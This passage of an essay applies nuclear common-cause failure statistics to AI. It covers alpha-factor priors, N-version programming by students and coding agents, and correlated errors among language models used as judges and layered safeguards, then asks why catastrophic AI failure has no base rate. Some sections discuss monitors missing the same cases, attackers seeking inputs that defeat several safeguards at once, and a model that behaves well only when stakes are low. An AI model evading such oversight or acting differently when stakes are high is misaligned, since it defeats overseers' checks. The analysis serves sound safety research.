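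For pairs of pumps, Zhang and colleagues count 13.8 double failures among 1,228 failure events, which gives α₂ a mean of 0.011, little more than half the generic 0.0205. Most of the difference comes from how the method counts independent failures, so it is weak evidence that pumps fail together less often than other equipment. As before, analysts estimate the share for pairs by scaling the total to an average group size, which they take from the groups that had co-failures. That average is 5.2 for all equipment and 3.2 for pumps. Using 5.2 for pumps too would have raised the mean to about 0.018, close to the generic value.

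The pump average is the better choice for pumps, so the pump prior is probably an improvement. The comparison gives more reason to doubt the generic prior. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that groups with co-failures usually differ in average size from groups with independent failures. If the right average for all equipment were 3 instead of 5.2, the generic mean would drop from 0.0205 to about 0.012.

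Dividing the data also leaves less in each part. To estimate complete failures of pumps, Zhang and colleagues had to fit their curve to just two points, the shares for groups of two and three. They left out the larger groups because none of the co-failures there was complete, but this discards useful evidence. Pumps in groups of four had 14 co-failures, none of them complete, yet the curve gives an estimate of 1.6 complete failures for them, about two-thirds of the total used to set the prior for α₄. The generator prior is based on only 15 co-failures of any kind.

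For well-documented equipment, the choice between the two priors hardly changes the estimate. Ma and Kvarfordt's record for motor-driven pumps that fail to start is equivalent to about 146 failure events. If the pump prior also contains roughly half a co-failure, replacing the generic prior with it lowers the estimate of α₂ only from about 0.0108 to 0.0097.

Both priors also overlap with current US data. The priors cover 1997–2015 and the data cover 2006–2020, so combining them counts ten years of experience twice. The effect is small because the priors have low weight, but the posterior is still somewhat narrower than the evidence justifies.

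### Separate estimates for each cause

Analysts can divide the pool by cause of failure as well as by equipment type. Suppose inspectors find one pump out of order because a technician followed a wrong procedure, and they want to know how likely the same mistake is to have disabled the second pump. A general α₂ also reflects wear, design faults and debris, which have nothing to do with this failure. The US nuclear industry objected on these grounds to using general alpha factors to judge particular incidents, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked Idaho National Laboratory to look for an alternative.

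The laboratory addressed this with the causal alpha factor model, which has separate parameters for failures due to the component itself, design, the environment, human action and other causes. Ma and colleagues built a prior distribution for each category. The prior for other causes has a mean α₂ of 0.0045, less than a quarter of the generic value, but it is based on nine co-failures.

Although this prior rests on very little evidence and should therefore yield quickly to new data, it carries the weight of 109 failure events, nearly five times as much as the generic prior, which draws on 268 co-failures. This happens because a constrained noninformative prior for a small share always contains about half a co-failure, which makes its total weight roughly 0.5 divided by its mean. A low mean therefore produces a heavy prior, regardless of how many events the analysts had.

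Both criticisms in Wishart and colleagues' 2026 review for the Electric Power Research Institute apply here. About a quarter of the estimates by cause are too uncertain to use, and removing co-failures caused by extreme environmental stress would change the environmental category most.

The results are also hard to interpret. For pumps that fail to start, the higher estimates of α₂ for design, human and environmental causes could mean that wear and other faults inside the component, which produce many single failures, seldom spread. But there were only four co-failures to divide among five causes, so the priors must account for much of the difference. The causal model would be more informative than the general one, but most equipment does not yet have enough data to estimate it reliably.

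### Using a set of priors

If several priors are defensible, an analyst can calculate the answer for all of them and report the range. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2014) apply this idea to alpha factors in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modeling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*. They describe each prior by its mean, t, and its weight in failure events, w. After n failure events with k co-failures, the posterior mean is

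(wt + k) / (w + n)

The data and the prior count equally when n equals w, so w sets how fast the estimate responds to experience. The analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit for each quantity instead of a single value. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly find values of w between 1 and 10 reasonable.

Take that range for w, and let t run from 0.0175 to 0.047, the lowest and highest means among the US priors. The possible estimates of α₂ are then:

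| Plant's record | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.0175 | 0.047 | 2.7 |
| 30 failure events, no co-failure | 0.0006 | 0.012 | 21 |
| 30 failure events, one co-failure | 0.029 | 0.037 | 1.3 |
| 300 failure events, no co-failure | 0.00006 | 0.0015 | 26 |

After one co-failure, the priors lead to nearly the same estimate. With no co-failures, the estimates differ more than they did before the plant had any data, because an empty record outweighs a light prior much sooner than a heavy one. A longer empty record lowers both limits but does not reduce the ratio between them. An analyst who reports a single posterior mean hides this spread, and in the second row could choose any figure within a factor of 21 by adjusting the prior.

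The single US prior gives 0.026 for the third row, below the whole range, because its weight of 27 holds the estimate closer to the industry's mean. Widening the range of w to include 27 would extend the range of estimates to include 0.026. Someone still has to use judgement to set the limits on w, but the method shows a regulator how much the answer depends on them.

Even the highest estimate in each row is a posterior mean, which averages over plausible values, and not an upper bound. Thirty failure events without a co-failure are still compatible with an α₂ of up to 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A safety case that needs a limit should use an upper bound like this one instead of the posterior mean.

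### Britain's gas-cooled reactors

All these methods need a pool of similar equipment. Britain built only 14 advanced gas-cooled reactors, to several designs, and no other country built any. British analysts could draw on foreign experience for diesel generators and other common equipment. But the gas-cooled reactors use carbon dioxide as a coolant instead of water, and components such as the circulators that drive the gas through the core have no close counterpart in records from water-cooled plants.

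The fleet's own record could not fill the gap. If all 14 reactors ran for 40 years, they would accumulate 560 reactor-years. Even with no complete co-failure of the circulators in that time, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one per 190 reactor-years, and that assumes the circulators in every design are alike.

An analyst could start from the US prior for pumps, since a circulator also moves a fluid with a rotating machine. But the seals, bearings, temperatures and maintenance differ, and no data show how much those differences matter for shared failures. The prior would then be a judgement about similarity presented as a statistic. For such components, analysts can make the judgement explicit by using a checklist to score the design's defences against shared causes.

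## Measuring how often AI models fail together

A tester can run the same inputs through any number of programs or AI models and compare each output with the correct one, whereas nobody can put two pumps or circulators through the same million demands. The tester knows the exact number of demands. Each output is right or wrong, so nobody has to estimate how degraded a component was or whether two faults overlapped in time.

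Software tests can also produce many co-failures quickly. One experiment in the 1980s used a few months of computer time to find 1,255 inputs on which two or more programs failed. By comparison, the international exchange has 440 events in which two or more components failed completely, from about 209,000 group-years.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

That experiment tested N-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program vote on each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote separately for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor, and each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs. They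 counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed together.

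Converting these counts to pairs, as the nuclear analysts do, makes them comparable with the equipment data. An average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs and an average program failed on 702, so β was about 0.018. This is close to the lowest value that the US reactor data support for pairs of components.

The pairs varied widely around the average. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. But of the 90 pairs with one faulty program from each university, 54 never failed together.

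About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Some students, for instance, tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. However, programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail on the same input only eight times.

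Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and its authors defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper rejected the assumption of independent failures only for one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and it allowed that several versions might still be more reliable than one.

### The same program written by coding agents

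In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which produced at most one program. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

More than half of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 predicted for independent programs. The ratio for the students' programs was about ten. This ratio counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty, so the lower figure does not by itself show that the agents' programs are closer to independence.

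The published counts imply that 18 of the 21 faulty programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those 18 failed on no others. This pattern reproduces the paper's voting results exactly. Two other programs shared the remaining ten co-failures. The last three rows of the table follow from the counts in the two papers, except for the figure of 131, which Ron and colleagues report.

| | Student programs | Agents' programs |
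|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per program, in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Beta for an average pair | 0.018 | 0.15 |
| Average failures of a three-program majority vote | 37 | 131 |

By this measure, the agents' programs shared their failures about eight times as much as the students' programs did. Individually, the agents' programs failed less often than the students', but groups of three agents' programs failed more often than groups of three students' programs. The two experiments generated their random inputs differently, so the failure rates are only roughly comparable.

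Almost all the agents' co-failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the program's conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a line, for example, the circle through them is very large.

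Ron and colleagues attribute such failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake seems to come from difficulty, since nothing in the question requires the circle to pass through the points. Clearer wording can remove an ambiguity for every program at once, but it will not necessarily prevent an error in geometry.

Changing the agent system or the language gave only limited protection against shared failures. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent system, 34 out of 52 (65 per cent) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 out of 158 (55 per cent) among pairs from different systems.

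Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, because voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that benefit came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and produced more than half of all the failures. A program that unreliable had only about a one in eight chance of passing the acceptance tests. Without that program, the averages fall to 173 and 123, so voting would have prevented less than a third of failures.

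The 429 co-failures contain less information than their number suggests, as do clustered failures in equipment records. The experiment provides closer to one or two observations than 429 for predicting how often agents' programs would fail together on a different task.

### How difficult inputs produce co-failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separately written programs fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on x. If two programs are chosen at random from that population, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

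joint failure = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

where p, the average of θ, is the probability that a single program fails. The independent prediction is p², so the variance in difficulty is exactly the amount by which joint failure exceeds it. Two programs fail independently overall only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that programs fail half the time on 10 per cent of inputs and 1 per cent of the time on the rest. Then

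- one program fails with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059
- two programs both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0251
- the independent prediction is 0.059² = 0.0035

The two programs fail together on 2.5 per cent of inputs, seven times the predicted 0.35 per cent. Nearly all the joint failures occur on the hard inputs. This excess does not require a shared fault, because the programs fail independently on any given input.

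The difficulty model resembles the binomial failure rate model for equipment. A hard input corresponds to a shock that gives each component the same chance of failing. Both models differ from the beta-factor model in the same way. In the example, a β of about 0.40 reproduces the joint failures of two programs. Under the beta-factor model, the probability that ten programs all fail would then be 0.024. Under the difficulty model, it is 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Adding programs keeps reducing the risk unless some inputs make every program fail, as lethal shocks make every component fail.

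This benefit requires that one correct program is enough and that it can be identified. In the example, a majority vote of three programs fails on 5.0 per cent of inputs, only slightly better than the 5.9 per cent for a single program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail on 1.0 per cent.

Eckhardt and Lee also examine how adding versions can increase the risk. Voting makes failure more likely on any input that more than half of the programs get wrong. If programs fail on the hard inputs 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, a single program fails on 6.9 per cent of all inputs, a vote of three on 6.5 per cent and a vote of seven on 7.1 per cent.

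### Choosing components that find different inputs difficult

The calculation changes if developers write the programs by different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to this case and show that diverse methods can reduce the probability of simultaneous failure. If θ_A and θ_B describe the difficulty of each input for the two methods, then

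joint failure = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs are hard for each method, as before, but none are hard for both. Two programs then fail together on only 0.11 per cent of inputs, less than a third of the rate expected if they failed independently.

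Hardware can behave the same way, with operating conditions such as heat or vibration in place of inputs. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends a model of redundant hardware whose failure probability varies between environments. It finds that deliberately diverse components could in theory do better than independent ones.

In practice, the covariance may well stay positive. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the model to an AI system that writes code and another that checks it. A flaw gets through if the first system introduces it and the second misses it, so the risk depends on whether the flaws the first tends to introduce are also hard for the second to detect. Ghanem argues that buying the two models from different companies does not ensure independence, because both may have learned from much the same public code. He expects tools that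 work on a different principle, such as formal proofs, to be more independent for the kinds of fault they cover.

Ghanem proposes measuring joint failures directly by comparing the checker's miss rate for flaws introduced by the code-writing model with its miss rate for flaws from another source. If it misses 30 per cent of the former and 10 per cent of the latter, the two systems fail together three times as often as they would if their failures were independent. He has not yet run this test on systems that write, defend and attack software, and he presents their tendency to fail together as a hypothesis.

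### Shared errors in language models

Studies of language models have mostly used multiple-choice questions, because public leaderboards already hold many models' answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 349 models on 12,032 questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For every pair of models, the paper calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

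| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random figure | 100% | 97.5% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm after allowing for accuracy and other features. Some models with no publicly stated connection made almost identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22 per cent of the test.

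Agreement rises much more with accuracy on Helm than on HuggingFace. For two models from different companies on Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression implies agreement of about 52 per cent if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. The corresponding figures on HuggingFace are about 39 and 45 per cent.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and they argue that this weakens the use of one model to supervise another. As Kim and colleagues describe it, Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity also corrects for accuracy and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Unlike Kim and colleagues' measure, it uses the probability that each model assigns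 to every answer, not just the model's final choice.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports high agreement. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

These results do not establish that better models are becoming more alike in how they work. Random guessing is a weak comparison because a good exam question often has one wrong answer that is much more tempting than the others. As models improve, they may make fewer careless errors and fail mainly on such questions, which would raise agreement even if the models had nothing in common. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement, since two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as sharing a wrong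 one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their measure treats all wrong answers alike even though accurate models may prefer those closer to the truth.

In the difficulty model, improvement can increase the shared fraction of failures in the same way. In the earlier example, 43 per cent of a program's failures coincided with a failure of the other program. If developers reduce the failure rate on easy inputs from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and leave the rate on hard inputs unchanged, that figure rises to 49 per cent. The programs are no more alike on any hard input, and they fail together no more often than before. The figure rises because they have lost most of their failures on easy inputs, which they rarely shared.

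### Why agreement on a wrong answer is not beta

Kim and colleagues' measure starts from the questions that both models got wrong, so it contains no information about how many such questions there are. Beta depends on exactly that number. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 out of 10,000 questions wrongly:

| How the errors fall | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both are wrong | Share of one model's errors where the other is also wrong |
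|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on different questions, with matching answers where they overlap | 100 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| On the same questions, with different answers | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the models are wrong together only as often as coincidence predicts, so β is zero although agreement is perfect. In the second row, β is 1 although the models never agree on a wrong answer. The study of Colombian law is closer to the first row than its 87 per cent suggests, since at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. All 15 models were wrong on the other 1.6 per cent, which is still far more than would be expected if they failed independently. Even if each model were wrong half the time, independent failures would make all of them wrong together on only one question in about 33,000.

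The measure an engineer needs depends on how the system combines its components. If one working safeguard is enough to stop a harmful action, the engineer needs the joint failure probability, which is the chance that all the safeguards fail on the same action, whether or not they fail in the same way.

A system that compares answers from three models will accept a wrong answer if all three give it, but if they give three different wrong answers, there is no majority and the system can stop or ask a person for help. Eckhardt and Lee count both outcomes as failures because they assume that a critical system has no safe way to stop, but many AI systems do have one.

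Agreement also matters when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each of several companies as a judge and treated its answers as correct. A judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading marks that error as correct. The judges therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. The probability that a judge misses an error in this way is the joint failure probability multiplied by the rate at which the two models agree when both are wrong, so an engineer needs both quantities.

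Direct measurements of joint failure are rarer than measurements of agreement. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested layered checks on the actions of AI agents. Two model judges each missed 10.5 per cent of cases, and 5.2 per cent of cases were missed by both, compared with the 1.1 per cent predicted for independent judges.

In a related example from hiring, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, since some applicants were poor matches for the job whom any sensible ranking would have placed low. The simulation had no correct answer for each applicant, so it can measure how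 often decisions coincide but not how often errors do.

### Whether the test inputs resemble real ones

A test set can yield thousands of co-failures and still give the wrong β, because β depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the programs. The table applies the earlier example to four mixes. In every row, programs fail half the time on hard inputs and 1 per cent of the time on easy ones.

| Hard inputs | One program fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Probability that B fails, given that A failed |
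|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.26% | 0.02% | 17% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 0.35% | 43% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 12.5% | 6.5% | 49% |

A tester whose inputs included no hard cases would conclude that the two programs failed independently. That would be correct for those inputs, and a larger test of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval. If an emergency then made half the inputs hard, the programs would fail together on one input in eight instead of one in 10,000.

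*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that testers can predict a program's reliability only if test cases occur as often as they would in real use. Reliability measured in one environment does not carry over to another. Companies have successfully used suitable testing methods, but these require knowledge of how the program will be used. For a reactor's protection system, a single test case may have to reproduce the changing temperatures, pressures and flows of an entire incident.

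Knight and Leveson considered their million inputs equivalent to about twenty years of operation, assuming that the radar would detect something unusual every ten minutes. The estimate holds only if the random inputs also resemble real radar signals. Ron and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from all the inputs their generator allowed, so every possible arrangement of points had the same weight regardless of how often it would occur in practice. The circle mistake is most likely to cause a failure when points lie nearly in a line. An object flying straight towards its target would produce many such points, so the 18 programs that failed together on 0.04 per cent of random inputs might fail together much more often in use.

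Language-model leaderboards have the same weakness. Their exam questions do not represent the requests that a deployed model receives, let alone the rare ones on which a shared error would do the most harm. If one request in 100,000 is such a case, a random sample as large as the Helm test would have an 87 per cent chance of containing none. Deliberate attacks are even harder to represent, because an attacker who looks for inputs that defeat several safeguards at once will submit them far more often than they would occur by chance.

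The programs in these experiments fail often enough to produce co-failures that can be counted, but a β measured on such common errors may be wrong for rare ones. Testing tends to remove the most frequent errors first, so the errors that survive in several programs may be the ones developers find hard to notice.

Testers can write inputs that imitate rare conditions, and these may expose a weakness that several models share. But to estimate β for real use from the results, testers must also know how often each condition will occur. They may be able to estimate this for a sensor fault or an unusual kind of request, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

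## Why a first catastrophic AI failure has no base rate

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases. Estimating one for the joint failure of several safeguards requires a population of comparable systems, the number of times their safeguards faced a real test, and the number of times all the safeguards failed. Reactor records provide this data for pumps, though imperfectly. For an AI failure that causes a global catastrophe, the number of joint failures is zero and, more seriously, the number of real tests is undefined.

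A real test of an AI system's safeguards, or demand, is an occasion on which the system would have caused a catastrophe without them. Suppose a model refuses to help someone make a biological weapon. If that person could have succeeded with the model's help, the refusal may have prevented a catastrophe, and the request counts as a demand. A request from a curious student with no laboratory would not count, but the log would contain the same refusal. Analysts would also have to agree on how capable a system must be before a failure of its safeguards could end in catastrophe. Depending on the threshold they chose, they might count thousands of demands so far or none. Smaller incidents, in which an AI system got past some of its safeguards, are useful as precursors, but they do not establish how many demands have occurred.

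Suppose the number of relevant past trials is zero. The upper limit for a record with no failures came from (1 − s)ⁿ, the chance that n trials contain no failure when each fails with probability s. With n = 0 this chance is 1 for every s, so the record rules out no value of s and the interval runs from 0 to 1. Beta can't be estimated from this record either, because it is a ratio of failure counts and both counts are zero. Co-failures measured on test inputs can't replace the missing data, because they come from a different population.

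### Laplace's rule and the choice of trial

Laplace's rule of succession produces a number from any record without failures. It starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the next trial fails is then

1 / (n + 2)

Littlewood and Strigini used the same rule for their estimate for a development method with an unbroken run of successes. Applying it to AI requires deciding what counts as a trial. One option is a year of AI research, counted from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the conventional start of the field. Another is a released model. In mid-2026, the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, included 168 models released since January 2023, or about 48 a year. A third is a user session, and the table is based on the assumption that there have been a round trillion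 sessions so far and that the annual number doubles every year.

| Trial | Trials without a catastrophe | Probability for the next trial | Probability for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AI research | 70 | 1 in 72 | 1.4% |
| Released model | 168 | 1 in 170 | 22% |
| User session | 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion | 50% |

The probabilities for the next trial differ by ten orders of magnitude, although all three are based on the same fact, that no catastrophe has happened. Part of the gap comes from the units, since a year contains many sessions. The last column puts the three on a common scale by using the rule's probability of at least one failure in the next m trials, m/(n + m + 1), and this reverses their order. If sessions double every year, next year will bring about as many as all previous years together, so m equals n and the probability of at least one failure is about one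 half.

A developer could therefore put the probability at one in a trillion and a critic could put it at 50 per cent, and neither would have made an arithmetic error. Their estimates differ because they chose different trials, when data should determine the estimate.

Before any trials have been observed (n = 0), Laplace's rule of succession gives a failure probability of one half, whatever counts as a trial. If each user session is a trial, the rule implies that the first session had an even chance of causing a catastrophe, which nobody believes. Most sessions also place no demand on the safeguards against catastrophe. A request for a soup recipe, for example, does not test them. If an analyst counts only real demands and finds none, the rule again returns one half, which is the average of the probabilities it started with.

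### Exchangeability

Counting trials makes sense only if they are exchangeable, meaning that an analyst would assign the same probability to a given set of results in any order. Thirty tests of one pump are nearly exchangeable if nobody modifies the pump between tests and it does not wear out. A single failure then provides about as much information about the pump whether it happens on the third test or the twenty-seventh.

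Even reactor equipment meets this condition only roughly. Idaho National Laboratory limits its US estimates to 15 years of data because plants have changed, but the number of co-failures still fell sharply within that window. AI systems change much faster. Epoch AI found in 2026 that 17 models had led its capabilities index since GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that pace, a 15-year window would include more than a hundred successive leading models.

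That comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and a new leader may be only a slightly improved version of an old one. Still, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 in April 2026. A catastrophe-free year when GPT-4 was the best model is weak evidence about a year with a far more capable one, because GPT-4 may have been unable to cause a catastrophe even if its safeguards had failed.

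Safeguards also change as developers retrain models, add monitors and remove filters that annoy users, so the group of components whose joint failure matters is seldom the same from one year to the next. Better safeguards would make the past record too pessimistic, while greater capability would make it too optimistic, and an analyst cannot tell from the record which effect is larger. Fitting a trend, as with the decline in reactor co-failures, would require failures at different levels of capability. A record with no failures is consistent with a constant risk, but also with one that rises steeply just beyond the last observation.

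Even if developers froze both the model and its safeguards, another difficulty would remain. The system might behave differently once failure would have large effects. Someone who intends to misuse it may wait until the gain is worth the attempt, and the model itself might act as intended only when little is at stake. This problem has the same structure as the earlier example of a standby generator that starts without a load in every test but stalls at full power.

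Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system would behave badly only when the stakes are very high. The system then completes 10,000 low-stakes trials without trouble. A system with this flaw would be as likely to pass those trials as one without it, so by Bayes' rule the probability stays at 10 per cent, even after ten million more. By contrast, Strigini's airline passenger could learn from 1,000 safe flights because a bad aircraft would very probably have crashed by then. The 10 per cent is an assumption, but the trials would leave any other starting figure unchanged too. Low-stakes trials can still expose faults that do not depend on the stakes, which is why developers run them.

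### Catastrophes that leave no observers

No one's own history can include a catastrophe that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this biases risk estimates downwards. The paper mainly covers natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, though it lists AI among the possible causes of human extinction.

Their simplest model has one period of the past in which a disaster strikes with probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q. Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The disaster strikes 500 of them and leaves survivors on 50. Another 500 escape it altogether. That makes 550 planets with someone left to study the past, and on only 50 of those, or one in eleven, do they find a disaster. In symbols, the share is

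PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true probability of a disaster is one half, 5.5 times the share of surviving planets with a disaster in their past. The gap grows as disasters become deadlier. If no planet can survive a disaster, no survivor will find one in its past, however probable disasters are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

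Evidence that does not depend on our having survived can remove survivorship bias from a risk estimate. For example, astronomers can use the masses and motions of nearby stars to estimate how often a passing star would throw the Earth out of its orbit. There is no comparable evidence for AI, because nobody has observed another civilisation developing it.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes the argument. He accepts that survivors tend to find unusually few disasters in their past. But survival is also evidence that disasters are rare, and in his analysis the two effects cancel.

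For example, suppose that P, now the probability of an eruption in each period, is either 1/2 or 1/11, and that Q is still 0.1. After eleven periods, the survivors find one eruption in the geological record.

- Life is 281 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if the rate is low.
- Given that life survived, finding exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely if the rate is high.
- Together, the evidence favours the low rate by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1.

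An observer safe on Mars, who could have seen the Earth destroyed, would also arrive at 72 to 1. Q drops out of the result because, once the number of eruptions is known, their deadliness doesn't change the estimate of how often they occur. Anyone who looks only at the second step will think that the record hides a high rate.

Thomas compares two studies of diet. In one, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat Mediterranean food and notes that none of them has died of a heart attack. This is worthless as evidence because the researcher would have found ten centenarians whether or not the diet worked. In the other, the researcher picks ten young people at random and all of them live to 100, which is good evidence for the diet. Thomas argues that survival on Earth can be informative in the same way as survival in the second study. He acknowledges that this conclusion depends on a disputed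 question in probability theory about when people should match their beliefs to known chances if the number of people who will ever exist depends on the outcome.

The essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reaches a similar result for the Cold War under two competing theories of how to reason from one's own existence. The self-sampling assumption treats an observer as a random draw from everyone in the actual world. The self-indication assumption gives extra weight to worlds that contain more people. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. Both theories then imply that survival favours the lower figure by 90 to 1, leaving a 1.1 per cent chance that the risk was 99 per cent.

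The shift is so large because one possibility is extreme and the other mild. If the two possible risks had been 20 and 10 per cent, survival would have lowered the probability of the higher figure only from 50 to 47 per cent. Surviving a danger once can rule out near-certain catastrophe, but it gives little evidence about which of two moderate risks is correct.

The objections to the anthropic shadow seem stronger than the argument for it, at least as a general reason to correct estimates upwards, but they do not supply a base rate for AI. Survival, if it is evidence at all, is evidence only about dangers that humanity has actually faced. By the rule of three, three years of exposure to systems capable of causing a catastrophe, without one occurring, would exclude only rates above about one a year. Thomas himself remarks that there is little to go on when a catastrophe would be of a new kind,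 arising from hypothetical technology. Observation selection matters only for disasters that leave nobody to record them. An AI failure that killed a million people would have left an abundant record, so the absence of such a failure is ordinary evidence.

### Base rates built from other cases

A first catastrophic AI failure has no precedent, so a forecaster can try to construct a base rate from other cases. The cases the forecaster treats as comparable form a reference class, and the usual candidates for AI are earlier technologies, extinctions and large accidents.

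The most developed method of this kind addresses a different question, which is when developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, presents the method and defines AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. As Epoch AI explains, the method treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown probability of success.

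Davidson found severe problems with using Laplace's rule for this and replaced it with a family of rules. The forecaster chooses the year from which trials count, a first-trial probability f, and a number of "virtual successes" v, which sets how fast the estimate responds to experience. After n years without success, the probability for the next year is

1 / (1/f + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which f is one half and v is 1. Davidson instead chose the inputs using common sense and comparisons with past technological developments. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8 per cent, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 per cent. These figures date from 2021, and he meant them as a starting point for further evidence.

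The formula shows how much the choice of f matters. With yearly trials from 1956, no success by 2020 and v at 1, the probability of AGI by 2036 would be:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The first column varies by a factor of 500 and the second by a factor of 13. The 64 years of unsuccessful research narrow the disagreement because researchers were trying to build general intelligence, or something close to it, in those years.

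The method loses this advantage if a forecaster applies it to a catastrophic failure. The trials would have to start when AI systems first became able to cause one. That moment was recent or is still to come, so n is close to zero and the formula returns roughly f, which is the forecaster's own judgement.

Freitas Groff (2023) used reference classes to estimate the prior probability that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070. Different ways of combining and interpreting the classes gave priors between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 per cent. The priors for the share of current human resources that AGI will control were much higher, between 5 and 60 per cent. He concludes that reference classes make a non-speculative case for concern, since the case does not depend on multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous loss. Most of the classes did not support odds of extinction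 above one half.

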